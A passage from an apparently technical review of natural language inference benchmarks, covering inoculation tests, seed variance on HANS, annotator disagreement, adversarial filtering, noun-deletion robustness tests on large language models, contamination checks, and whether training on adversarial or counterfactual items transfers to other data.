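| Rises close to the original score | Holds | The original training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
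| Hardly changes | Holds | The model has a weakness that brief exposure can't fix | Spelling, length |
| Usually rises | Falls | The two sets conflict, for example because one has an artefact that the other lacks | Numbers |

On the word-overlap and negation tests, training on 100 items closed over 90% of ESIM's performance gap. That is less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training data, so ESIM clearly had no deep difficulty with these items. But every negation item ends in "and false is not true", and a model can close the gap by learning to ignore that phrase. The result is therefore little evidence of how well ESIM handles negation elsewhere.

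The spelling result is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues also tried a version of ESIM that takes individual characters as input, and it improved no more than the ordinary one. They call this a fundamental weakness of the model, which seems too strong. A misspelling takes a different form in each item, so a few hundred examples may be too few to learn from. On the length test, ESIM started only 2.5 points below its original score, so there was little loss to recover.

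On the number test, ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 items and the Decomposable Attention model after 750, but both lost accuracy on MNLI. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, so Liu and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation and found that three rules label over 80% of the items correctly. They report that 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and that 95% of these are neutral. But Naik and colleagues built the neutral items with that phrase in the premise, so Liu and colleagues probably named either the wrong label or the wrong sentence. Whichever it was, the phrase still predicts the label almost every time it appears there.

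A stronger encoder can show the same trade-off. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied the method to a RoBERTa-large model that judges hypotheses against tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered items raised the model's scores on difficult altered items but lowered its scores on the original test sets.

The method needs a test set with a fair mix of labels. All the items in Naik and colleagues' antonym test are contradictions, so a model trained on a few of them will learn to answer "contradiction". The method also cannot detect bad labels. If the labels are wrong in a regular way, the model can learn the pattern and the gap closes. If they are wrong at random, more training does not close the gap, and the result looks like a weakness of the model.

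### The same model trained a hundred times

Luck can also produce a low score. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training items and the random starting weights of the added output layer. They then tested every run on HANS, where a model that relies on word overlap fails the non-entailed items.

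| Accuracy over 100 runs (%) | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, non-entailed lexical-overlap items | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager." | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| – "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | 0 | 1 | 4 |
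| HANS, non-entailed subsequence items | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, non-entailed constituent items | 3 | 13 | 24 |

The 100 runs perform very similarly on MNLI. All of them gave the right answer to the same 6,526 of the 9,815 items and the wrong answer to the same 526, some of which look mislabelled. But on the lexical-overlap items, one run can score ten times as high as another.

This explains why published scores for the smaller BERT on these items differ so much. *UNMASK* reports 9.5%, the original HANS paper reports 16%, and Chien and Kalita report 54.7%, all within the range of the 100 runs.

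Variation between runs also weakens some comparisons between models. Chien and Kalita tested the smaller version of MT-DNN, a BERT with extra training on nine language tasks, and it scored 73% on the same items. They credit the extra tasks for its 18-point lead over BERT. But the standard deviation across the 100 BERT runs was 12 points. If MT-DNN varies as much, the difference between single runs of the two models has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2), so chance alone could easily produce a lead of that size. Even with ten runs of each model, the difference between their averages would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

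The failures on passive sentences and on subsequence items are more trustworthy, because no run did well on them.

The runs also make it harder to attribute a low score to either a weak model or poor training data, because all 100 had the same architecture and the same data. The run that scored 66% on swapped subjects and objects shows that BERT can learn from MNLI to use word order, though the run that scored zero did not learn this. Both strategies apparently work about equally well on MNLI, and small random differences in training determine which one a run learns. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that supports this view. The runs that did well on lexical overlap and those that did badly lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low loss with higher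 loss between them.

### Items on which people disagree

Disputed labels limit the score that a model can reasonably reach. An official SNLI or MNLI label can be based on three votes out of five. Asking more people would settle the label if the other two voters were careless, but not if they read the sentences differently.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this by asking 50 people to rate each of 500 pairs from five datasets on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest: a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several peaks. If disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the extra peaks would not help predict the ratings set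 aside. One peak was enough for most pairs. Where the two models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better, so people had split into groups with different answers on those pairs.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, checked the official labels of about 3,100 SNLI and MNLI development items on which only three of the original five people had agreed. They collected 100 new labels for each item and named the resulting dataset ChaosNLI. One SNLI caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, with the hypothesis that she is listening to music. The official label is entailment, by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose neutral. On another hypothesis, about a person gliding under a parachute, the new raters split evenly between entailment and neutral.

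The new majority differed from the official label on 25% of the relabelled SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI ones, or 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. A model that always gave the most popular answer would therefore score at most about 96% on SNLI and 95% on MNLI, and probably less, since nobody relabelled the items on which four of the original five annotators had agreed. The best encoders already score about 91% on MNLI, so they have much less room to improve than they would if the ceiling were 100%.

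Models also make most of their errors on the low-agreement items. The table compares RoBERTa-large with the majority vote of another 100 people, who labelled a sample of 200 items from each dataset.

| Accuracy on low-agreement items (%) | SNLI, official labels | SNLI, new labels | MNLI, official labels | MNLI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 75 | 79 | 67 | 64 |
| Majority of 100 people | 78 | 94 | 66 | 86 |

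RoBERTa matches human performance when scored against the official MNLI labels but is 22 points behind when scored against the new ones. The official labels don't show this gap because they poorly reflect what most people think about these items.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal suggest scoring models on the whole spread of human opinion instead. Let p be the shares of people who choose each label, q the model's probabilities, and m the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon distance between p and q is

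√(½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)),

which is zero when the model's probabilities match the human shares exactly. On the MNLI items, RoBERTa-large scored 0.31, no better than the 0.30 that comes from giving each label a probability of one third. The second group of 100 people scored 0.07. These encoders learned from single labels, so nothing in their training taught them how opinions divide. Researchers still use the dataset for work on language models, for example in *SHALA-LLM* (2026), which deals with ambiguous labels.

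*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists ten causes of disagreement among annotators, grouped under unclear sentence meaning, incomplete instructions and the behaviour of individual annotators. For example, annotators may disagree about whether "some students came" implies that not all of them did. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that NLI systems should detect such ambiguity instead of treating it as a flaw in the data.

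Disagreement over labels may affect challenge sets more than ordinary data. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an attempt to collect labels for sentences like "she began the book", where the reader has to supply "reading" or "writing". The researchers suspect that focusing on one phenomenon exposes disagreements that are harder to see in a large, mixed dataset. HANS should be less affected, because its labels follow from sentence structure and trained linguists agreed with nearly all of them.

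### Test sets filtered with a model

Choosing items by a model's errors can also change which of several models looks best. ANLI suggested as much, but with only two kinds of target model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the idea with 18 encoders. They used an adversarial filtering method called AFLite:

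1. One encoder, the adversary, turns each item into a vector.
2. The program trains many simple classifiers on random samples of the training vectors.
3. It deletes the items that a large enough share of these classifiers label correctly, then repeats the process on what is left.

Phang and colleagues used each of 18 encoders in turn to filter the development sets of MNLI, SNLI and two commonsense benchmarks. They then tested all 18 encoders, fine-tuned separately, on each filtered set.

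Stronger adversaries left harder items. Most of the encoders scored 80–90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the items left by the strongest adversary. The encoders' ranking also changed from one adversary to the next, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Some of this change is probably noise, because a few items can move a model several places when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, not far above guessing.

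Noise can't explain the changes in rank among the encoders used as adversaries. Apart from the weakest encoders, which already ranked too low to fall far, nearly every encoder dropped several places on the set it was used to filter, and none rose. Random reshuffling would have moved some of them up.

Stronger adversaries left items on which the original annotators had agreed less. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether these items are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Ambiguity and mislabelling are a serious concern because, in ChaosNLI, the official label was not the most popular choice for almost a third of the MNLI items. A filtered set could therefore give a lower score to the model that agrees most closely with most people. Combining several adversaries might make the ranking fairer, but it would not remove the disputed items, because filtering with any of the adversaries increased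 their share.

Phang and colleagues also trained the encoders on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored at about chance. The largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-large, the target model, scored clearly below chance. These rounds were hard for nearly all the models, so selecting examples that RoBERTa-large got wrong doesn't account for all their difficulty. But the target model's score exaggerates that difficulty, and Phang and colleagues advise against using it to measure how hard a test set is.

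### High scores on damaged text

A model can also score well for reasons unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure. One way to check is to remove the information needed to answer the items and see whether the model still scores well. Suppose the premise is "The clinic bought a scanner." "The clinic never bought a scanner" contradicts it, while "The clinic never bought a printer" is neutral. With the nouns deleted, both hypotheses become "The never bought a", so no method can get both right. A model trained on data where "never" usually marks a contradiction will still do well on average, because it will answer "contradiction" both times and most items with "never" are contradictions.

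High accuracy is a bad sign on damaged text, such as sentences with their nouns deleted, but not on text with a spelling mistake. The meaning of misspelled text is still recoverable, whereas deleting the nouns often removes the information that determines the label. If a model relied on that information, its accuracy should fall towards chance without it. Some items can still be answered, so accuracy slightly above chance is no cause for suspicion.

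Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models and several fine-tuned encoders with 19 kinds of damage, though the hosted models faced only some of them. They deleted one class of words at a time, kept only certain classes, shuffled the words or removed the premise. Their measure R is the share of above-chance performance that survives. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MNLI items and 72.8% without nouns, and guessing scores 33.3%, so

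R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) ≈ 72.

When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had a model's answer scores, they corrected for its bias towards one answer by subtracting each answer's average score over all items, then choosing the answer with the highest corrected score. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on MNLI without nouns, this raised R from 22% to 49%.

The table gives R for three datasets. RTE is an older entailment benchmark, and the ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

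| Performance kept (%) | No nouns: MNLI | No nouns: RTE | No nouns: ANLI | Shuffled: MNLI | Shuffled: ANLI | No premise: MNLI | No premise: ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 19 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 30 | 19 | 52 | 2 | 39 | 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 40 | 14 | 52 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 40 | 29 | 46 | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 48 | 26 | 46 | 26 | 26 | 37 |
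| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 37 | 25 | 42 | 21 | 29 | 33 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 29 | 25 | 32 | 18 | 17 | 32 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 17 | 23 | – | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning first | 43 | 34 | 38 | – | – | – | – |

When nouns were removed, the systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. The two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, kept almost the same share on MNLI, although one is more than four times as large as the other.

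Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, is the exception. Its 43% on MNLI is unremarkable, but it scored 38% on ANLI, more than any other system. This result comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, and its scores were not corrected for answer bias. Without that correction, DeepSeek's MNLI and ANLI scores would also have been close, so it is too early to conclude that reasoning removes the pattern.

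Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the contrast to shortcuts that remain in MNLI but that ANLI's writers mostly avoided. Results on RTE support this explanation. Nobody wrote RTE to fool a model, but a classifier that sees only its hypotheses does no better than chance, and without nouns the models kept far less of their accuracy on RTE than on MNLI.

A competing explanation is that ANLI's items often depend on a name or a date, so deleting words may remove more of what they test. Deleting numbers reduced Qwen's performance by 3% on MNLI and 32% on ANLI. Models can also answer some ANLI items without the premise. When the premise was removed, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Muse Glimmer kept more of their performance on ANLI than on MNLI, perhaps because many ANLI hypotheses are claims about real people and places covered in their training data.

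Comparing items within MNLI gives stronger evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis divided the items by whether a simple hypothesis-only classifier gets them right. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the items the classifier got right when nouns were removed, and 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not" and "never", it lost more on those items than on the others. Qwen and the smaller OLMo showed the same reversal. The hosted models did not show this pattern on MNLI, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the items the classifier got right when nouns were removed.

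### Whether the models had seen the items

Memorisation could also explain why a model gets a damaged item right. MNLI has been public for years, and if its test items were in a model's pre-training data, the model might recognise one even with the nouns missing. Researchers call this overlap benchmark contamination. It could inflate scores on intact items too. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for it in three ways:

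- **Guessing a hidden word.** They hid one word per item and asked Qwen to supply it. At first Qwen recovered 43–70% of the words in tasks with two sentences, which looked like memorisation, but it could often copy the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and ANLI's items were about as easy to complete as MNLI's.
- **Scoring rare words.** A model tends to assign higher probability to the unusual words in a text that it has seen before. By this measure, OLMo 3 32B was most familiar with rounds 1 and 2 of ANLI, whose premises come from Wikipedia.
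- **Searching the training data.** The data for the OLMo models is public, so they searched an earlier version of it for exact 13-word sequences. They found matches for 72% and 71% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds, but only 21% of MNLI's. Of the longer hypotheses, which a copy of the benchmark would also contain, they found only 1–4%.

Scores fell more on ANLI than on MNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity with the text protected a model from damage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared items whose premises they had found with items whose premises they had not. Across the four models they ran themselves, seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, in both directions, where chance alone would produce about four.

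These checks detect familiar source text better than they detect a memorised benchmark. A model can have read a Wikipedia passage without seeing the hypothesis and label that a worker added to it. The search also misses reformatted copies and provides no evidence about models whose training data is private.

The items that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built from new Wikipedia text avoid this problem because none of the models can have seen them. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote the hypotheses for the MNLI-style and cue-free items. Another 52 items pair sentences from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles, which brings the total to 368. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and only items whose labels matched those answers stayed in the set.

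Removing the nouns lowered the models' accuracy less on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones, and least on the MNLI-style items that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve. The drop was 11 to 28 points smaller on those than on the other MNLI-style items, and the difference was reliable for seven of the eight models. The hosted models showed this effect on the MNLI-style items but not on MNLI itself. However, the MNLI-style items may contain unusually strong cues. The classifier, trained on MNLI, got 65.5% of them right, compared with 54.3% on MNLI and 41.9% on the cue-free items, so the effect on MNLI is probably smaller.

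A model that has memorised nothing can therefore still score well on items with the nouns removed, as long as those items contain cues like MNLI's. RoBERTa's results support this, because it learned to use such cues from MNLI's training items and did not need to see the test items. But none of this shows that the models have not memorised MNLI, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say they can't rule it out, particularly for the hosted models. They recommend publishing a hypothesis-only analysis alongside any robustness result and, where possible, testing on items newer than the model's training data.

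## Whether gains from adversarial items carry over to other data

Training a model on challenge items usually raises its score on similar ones. The gains transfer if the model also improves on items unlike those it trained on, which can range from a familiar template with new nouns to ordinary, unedited text from a new source. Gains from adversarial training are large on items close to the training data but shrink quickly as the items become less similar. Most experiments have found little or no benefit on ordinary text from new sources.

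### From one sentence pattern to another

The inoculation experiments tested the narrowest transfer, because the same rules produced their training and test items. Gains from training on HANS items carried over slightly further. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) reports that this training also helped on another word-overlap test, but only on sentences about as long as those in HANS.

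Min and colleagues used transfer to find out why BERT fails on HANS. One possibility was that pre-training had not taught BERT enough about sentence structure. It would then have to learn each construction separately, and practice on one would hardly help with the others. The other possibility was that BERT had the knowledge but MNLI rarely required it, in which case a few examples of one construction should improve many. They tested this as follows:

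1. They took a sentence with a subject, verb and object from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos."
2. A program swapped the subject and object, giving "16 El Grecos contain this small collection."
3. The original became the premise and the swapped version the hypothesis, with the label neutral. Some of these labels are wrong, because if the buyer met the seller, the seller also met the buyer.
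4. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI's training data and fine-tuned BERT 15 times on each mixture.

Accuracy stayed at 84% on MNLI but rose from 28% to 73% on HANS's non-entailed lexical-overlap items with the largest set. The table includes the entailed items and compares those models with McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 BERT runs, which used only MNLI.

| HANS items (accuracy, %) | Non-entailed, before | Non-entailed, after | Entailed, before | Entailed, after |
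|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 100 | – | – |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 | 89 | 100 | 86 |
| Relative clause | 33 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Passive | 1 | 13 | 100 | 67 |
| All subsequence items | 5 | 23 | 99 | 85 |
| All constituent items | 13 | 18 | 99 | 97 |

The 100% in the first row is accuracy on items built in nearly the same way as the training pairs. The next two rows are good evidence of transfer, because the gains of about 50 points on non-entailed items are far larger than the losses on entailed ones. On subsequence items, the models gained 18 points on the non-entailed half and lost 14 on the entailed half, so most of the apparent gain came from answering "entailment" less often. Overall accuracy on HANS rose only from 57% to 62%.

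Average accuracy across the two halves fell from about 50% to 40% for passives, because the models now rejected a third of the correct inferences, such as the one from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had usable knowledge of several constructions but may lack it for passives. Randomly shuffling the words of MNLI sentences brought no improvement, so the gains depended on sentence structure.

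### From one type of edit to another

The counterfactual SNLI pairs that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected are more varied, because crowd workers chose how to change each label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted these edits into six types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original items and 700 edited versions, all with the same type of edit, and compared it with a baseline trained on a similar number of ordinary SNLI items. Each figure below is an average over five runs.

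| Training data (accuracy, %) | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantifier changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

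Training on word replacements improved accuracy on word replacements but lowered it on the other five types. Training on insertions also improved accuracy on deletions, which are the same edit in reverse, but lowered it by 14 points on negation. Training on phrase replacements, a broad category that overlaps with several others, gave better results than the baseline on three types and worse results on three. Some of these averages are imprecise, with standard deviations of up to five points between runs.

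Joshi and He explain the losses with an example. The premise describes a lady beside her two children, who are eating a pizza. A worker changes the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" to "drinking something", which changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Let y be 1 for entailment and −1 for contradiction, and let b be any feature that the edit does not change. Over the original and edited items, the sum of b × y is b − b = 0, so b no longer predicts the label.

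Counterfactual data is meant to produce this cancellation when b is an artefact. But the cancellation also applies to the word "two", which a model needs to reject "The three children near the lady are eating something". A model trained only on edits to verbs could learn to ignore numbers. Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear model, adding such incomplete edits to the training data can be worse than leaving them out if the edited features carry too little of the information about the label.

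More varied edits should reduce this problem. Joshi and He kept the size of the training set fixed and found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) similarly reports that, in sentiment classification, freer rewrites improved accuracy on new data more than minimal edits did, though the rewrites still had to be moderately similar to the originals.

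### From one challenge set to another

Nie and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI did better on some of Naik and colleagues' stress tests than one trained on the same data without ANLI. These scores are for the matched genres, except on the number test, which has only one version.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 62.1 | 80.6 |
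| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Length | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Spelling | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Hard part of SNLI | 84.5 | 84.7 |

The large gain on numbers is consistent with the many items in ANLI's first two rounds that require numerical reasoning. The antonym gain may only reflect more frequent "contradiction" answers, which are always correct on that test. Scores on negation and word overlap barely changed, although Nie and colleagues also describe ANLI as particularly useful for these.

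Training on counterfactual pairs can make a model perform worse on other data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 1,700 SNLI items plus about 6,600 edited versions of them. This model did worse on the negation stress test than a RoBERTa trained on the original items alone. The researchers suspect that the edits strengthened the association between negation words and contradiction. Joshi and He likewise found that the crowdsourced edits made both the negation and word-overlap artefacts worse.

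In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of changing how a model trains on SNLI: adding MNLI, adding automatically altered copies of the SNLI items, using a debiasing method that accounts for known artefacts, and using AFLite to discard the easiest 90% of the data. They tested each resulting RoBERTa model on a diagnostic set from the GLUE benchmark, the stress tests and HANS. They measured robustness to attacks by applying six kinds of automatic edit to SNLI test items. The table shows HANS separately from the average of the other seven scores.

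| Training (accuracy, %) | SNLI | Seven other scores | HANS | Edited SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI alone | 89.6 | 68.4 | 46.1 | 79.7 |
| SNLI and MNLI | 87.8 | 68.7 | 50.8 | 80.0 |
| SNLI and altered copies | 87.2 | 68.5 | 50.7 | 80.0 |
| SNLI with debiasing | 81.8 | 68.6 | 51.2 | 80.1 |
| Hardest 10% of SNLI | 62.6 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 64.3 |

Gokhale and colleagues average all ten challenge scores. Filtering had the highest average, 65.8% compared with 61.7% for SNLI alone, but it did worst on the edited items. They conclude that a method can help on new data and still leave a model less robust to attacks. The other three methods slightly improved both scores.

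For NLI, both parts of that conclusion have less support than they appear to. The entire gain from filtering came from HANS, and the other seven scores stayed the same on average. Two of the three HANS scores for SNLI alone were below 30%, so they probably cover only the non-entailed items, where a model scores higher by answering "entailment" less often.

The filtered model's low score on edited items mostly reflects its low accuracy on SNLI itself. It got 62.6% of unedited items right and 64.3% of edited ones, so the edits did not lower its accuracy. The model trained on all of SNLI was ten points less accurate on the edited items than on the unedited ones. In a separate test, the filtered model was slightly more vulnerable to the BAE attack, which needed an average of 51 queries to fool it, compared with 54 for the SNLI model.

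### Ordinary data

Adding ANLI to the training data hardly changes scores on SNLI and MNLI. Nie and colleagues trained these models on growing collections of data:

| Model and training data (accuracy, %) | SNLI | MNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| BERT: the same, plus ANLI | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa: the same, plus FEVER | 92.7 | 90.6 |
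| RoBERTa: the same, plus FEVER and ANLI | 92.6 | 91.0 |

The ANLI paper presents RoBERTa's results as the best yet on both datasets, citing an earlier MNLI score of 90.2%. But its RoBERTa model scored 90.8% on MNLI without training on ANLI, so ANLI can account for only about 0.2 points of the improvement.

Nie and colleagues also replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with an equal number of ANLI items. In one comparison, accuracy on ANLI's first round rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.5% to 92.3% and accuracy on matched MNLI rose from 89.8% to 90.3%. They conclude that adversarial data is more efficient than ordinary data. This is clearly true for accuracy on ANLI, but the differences on SNLI and MNLI are too small to support the conclusion for those datasets.

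The models in these comparisons had also trained on SNLI and MNLI, so the results mainly show that adding ANLI does little harm. A RoBERTa trained only on ANLI, which is a better test of transfer, scored 83.5% on SNLI and 86.3% on matched MNLI, so it learned a great deal about ordinary NLI from items written to fool a model. Nie and colleagues point out that these scores match those of a BERT trained on nearly six times as much data from SNLI and MNLI. But RoBERTa is the stronger encoder, and they did not test a RoBERTa trained on an equally small sample of ordinary data from another source.

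Huang and colleagues tested whether counterfactual pairs help more than the same amount of ordinary data. They trained models on 8,300 original and edited items or on one of five samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI items, and tested them on MNLI, which none of the models had trained on. They ran each kind of training 20 times with varied settings. Models trained on the counterfactual data were no more accurate than those trained on the ordinary samples, though they were more accurate than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

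A likely reason is that minimal edits repeat most of the original text. The counterfactual set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in ordinary data of the same size. Huang and colleagues argue that if editing an item takes as long as writing a new one, there is no clear reason to collect edits for training. They still recommend edited items for testing, where a model can't benefit from learning the workers' habits.

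A randomised experiment on question answering gave a less favourable result for adversarial data. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either in the usual way or while trying to fool a model. Without random assignment, adversarial projects may attract different writers. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of data from other sources. The workers wrote only one round of questions, so the experiment did not test what would happen if the target model kept improving.

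### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether more rounds would help. Repeating ANLI's procedure many times at full scale would have been too expensive, so they used only ten premises, which were paragraphs from Project Gutenberg on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. The task had two labels, entailed and not entailed.

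Separate groups of workers wrote hypotheses under three conditions:

- **No model:** workers wrote hypotheses without seeing a model's answers.
- **Static model:** workers tried to fool a RoBERTa that stayed the same throughout.
- **Dynamic model:** workers tried to fool a RoBERTa that the researchers retrained after every round on all the data collected so far.

Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, 550 in each of 20 rounds. Other workers labelled each hypothesis without seeing the intended answer, and it stayed in the data only if the first three agreed or four out of five did. That left 7,684 items from the first group, 7,102 from the second and 6,911 from the third.

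For the main test, eight NLI researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten premises. They meant these to be difficult but did not check them against a model, so the test's design did not favour the adversarial groups. After the team removed 21 items that crowd workers often got wrong, people scored 93.2% on the rest.

After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data reached 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for ordinary data. The model trained on static data scored between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

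The dynamic data also helped a different encoder, ALBERT, which scored 69.1% before training on the new items, 83.1% after training on the ordinary ones, 84.6% with the static set and 85.8% with the dynamic set. It made about 16% fewer errors with the dynamic data than with the ordinary data, a smaller reduction than RoBERTa's. Some of the benefit therefore seems specific to models like the one the workers were trying to fool.

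Dynamic items cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues consider them better value because the ordinary data stopped helping. The dynamic items were also longer and more varied. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.7% on them, compared with 75.4% on the ordinary items, so their hypotheses contained fewer artefacts that reveal the label.

The main limitation is that the training and test items shared the same ten premise paragraphs. With roughly 700 training hypotheses about each paragraph, a model can learn many details specific to it. For example, one training item from the no-model group states that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, and one test item claims that his wife was named Margaret Hastwell. Better coverage of such details would raise the test score even if the model learned nothing useful for other texts.

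Wallace and colleagues tested the final models on HANS and on MNLI's mismatched genres to see whether the benefits extended further. All three scored about the same as each other and as the original RoBERTa, which had not trained on any of the new items. The 26% reduction in errors is therefore good evidence of a gain on new questions about familiar passages, but the study found no improvement on new passages.

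### Items written by language models

Language models can make it much cheaper to cover more premises and sentence types. In *WANLI* (2022), a language model generates examples, and workers revise and evaluate them instead of writing from scratch. This addresses the lack of variety in crowdsourced writing without relying on the model to label its own output correctly.

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *VAULT*, automate the whole process. Their system starts with a RoBERTa fine-tuned on SNLI and works in five steps:

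1. For an SNLI premise, retrieve similar SNLI items with each of the three labels.
2. Put these in a prompt and ask Llama 4 Scout to write a new hypothesis with a chosen label.
3. Keep the hypothesis only if RoBERTa gets it wrong.
4. Ask three other language models to label it, and keep it only if all three agree with the intended label.
5. Add the remaining items to the training data, retrain RoBERTa and repeat.

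Two retrieval methods each produced about 30,000 candidates, of which 6,637 and 5,991 were usable. In the best configuration, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0% to 81.0% on ANLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MNLI. All the generated items used SNLI premises, so the ANLI and MNLI gains are on data outside the training set. These gains would be strong evidence of transfer if the scores were reliable.

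There are good reasons to doubt the ANLI figures that Kazoom and colleagues report. Their RoBERTa scored 75.0% on ANLI before any adversarial training, but in experiments by Nie and colleagues, a larger RoBERTa trained on both SNLI and MNLI averaged only 31.1%. Kazoom and colleagues' model also scored 20 points higher on ANLI than on MNLI, whereas every encoder that Nie and colleagues tested scored much lower on ANLI. Kazoom and colleagues do not explain their figures, which could result from a different selection of test items or a mistake in matching the labels.

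There is a similar problem with the comparison to GNLI, a set of 685,000 synthetic items that do not target any model's errors. According to Kazoom and colleagues, training on GNLI raised their RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy only to 57.6%. They also list 82.2% for T5-Small, a smaller model trained on GNLI. If that score is right, something other than a lack of adversarial training probably explains RoBERTa's low starting accuracy on MNLI.

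Even with reliable scores, the experiment would need another control to show that targeting RoBERTa's errors helped. The new hypotheses average 16 or 17 words, about twice the length of SNLI's, so training on any set of longer sentences might improve results on MNLI. Training on an equal number of Llama's hypotheses that RoBERTa had labelled correctly would separate the effect of length from the effect of targeting errors. The paper also describes the best mixture of data both as four adversarial items per original and as four originals per adversarial item, so anyone repeating the work would have to determine which is correct.

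### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the results conflict because the researchers used different baselines. Huang and colleagues found that counterfactual pairs improved accuracy on MNLI when added to a small set of original items, but not when compared with the same number of new SNLI items. The first comparison shows that the pairs contain useful information, but the second matters more for deciding what to collect.

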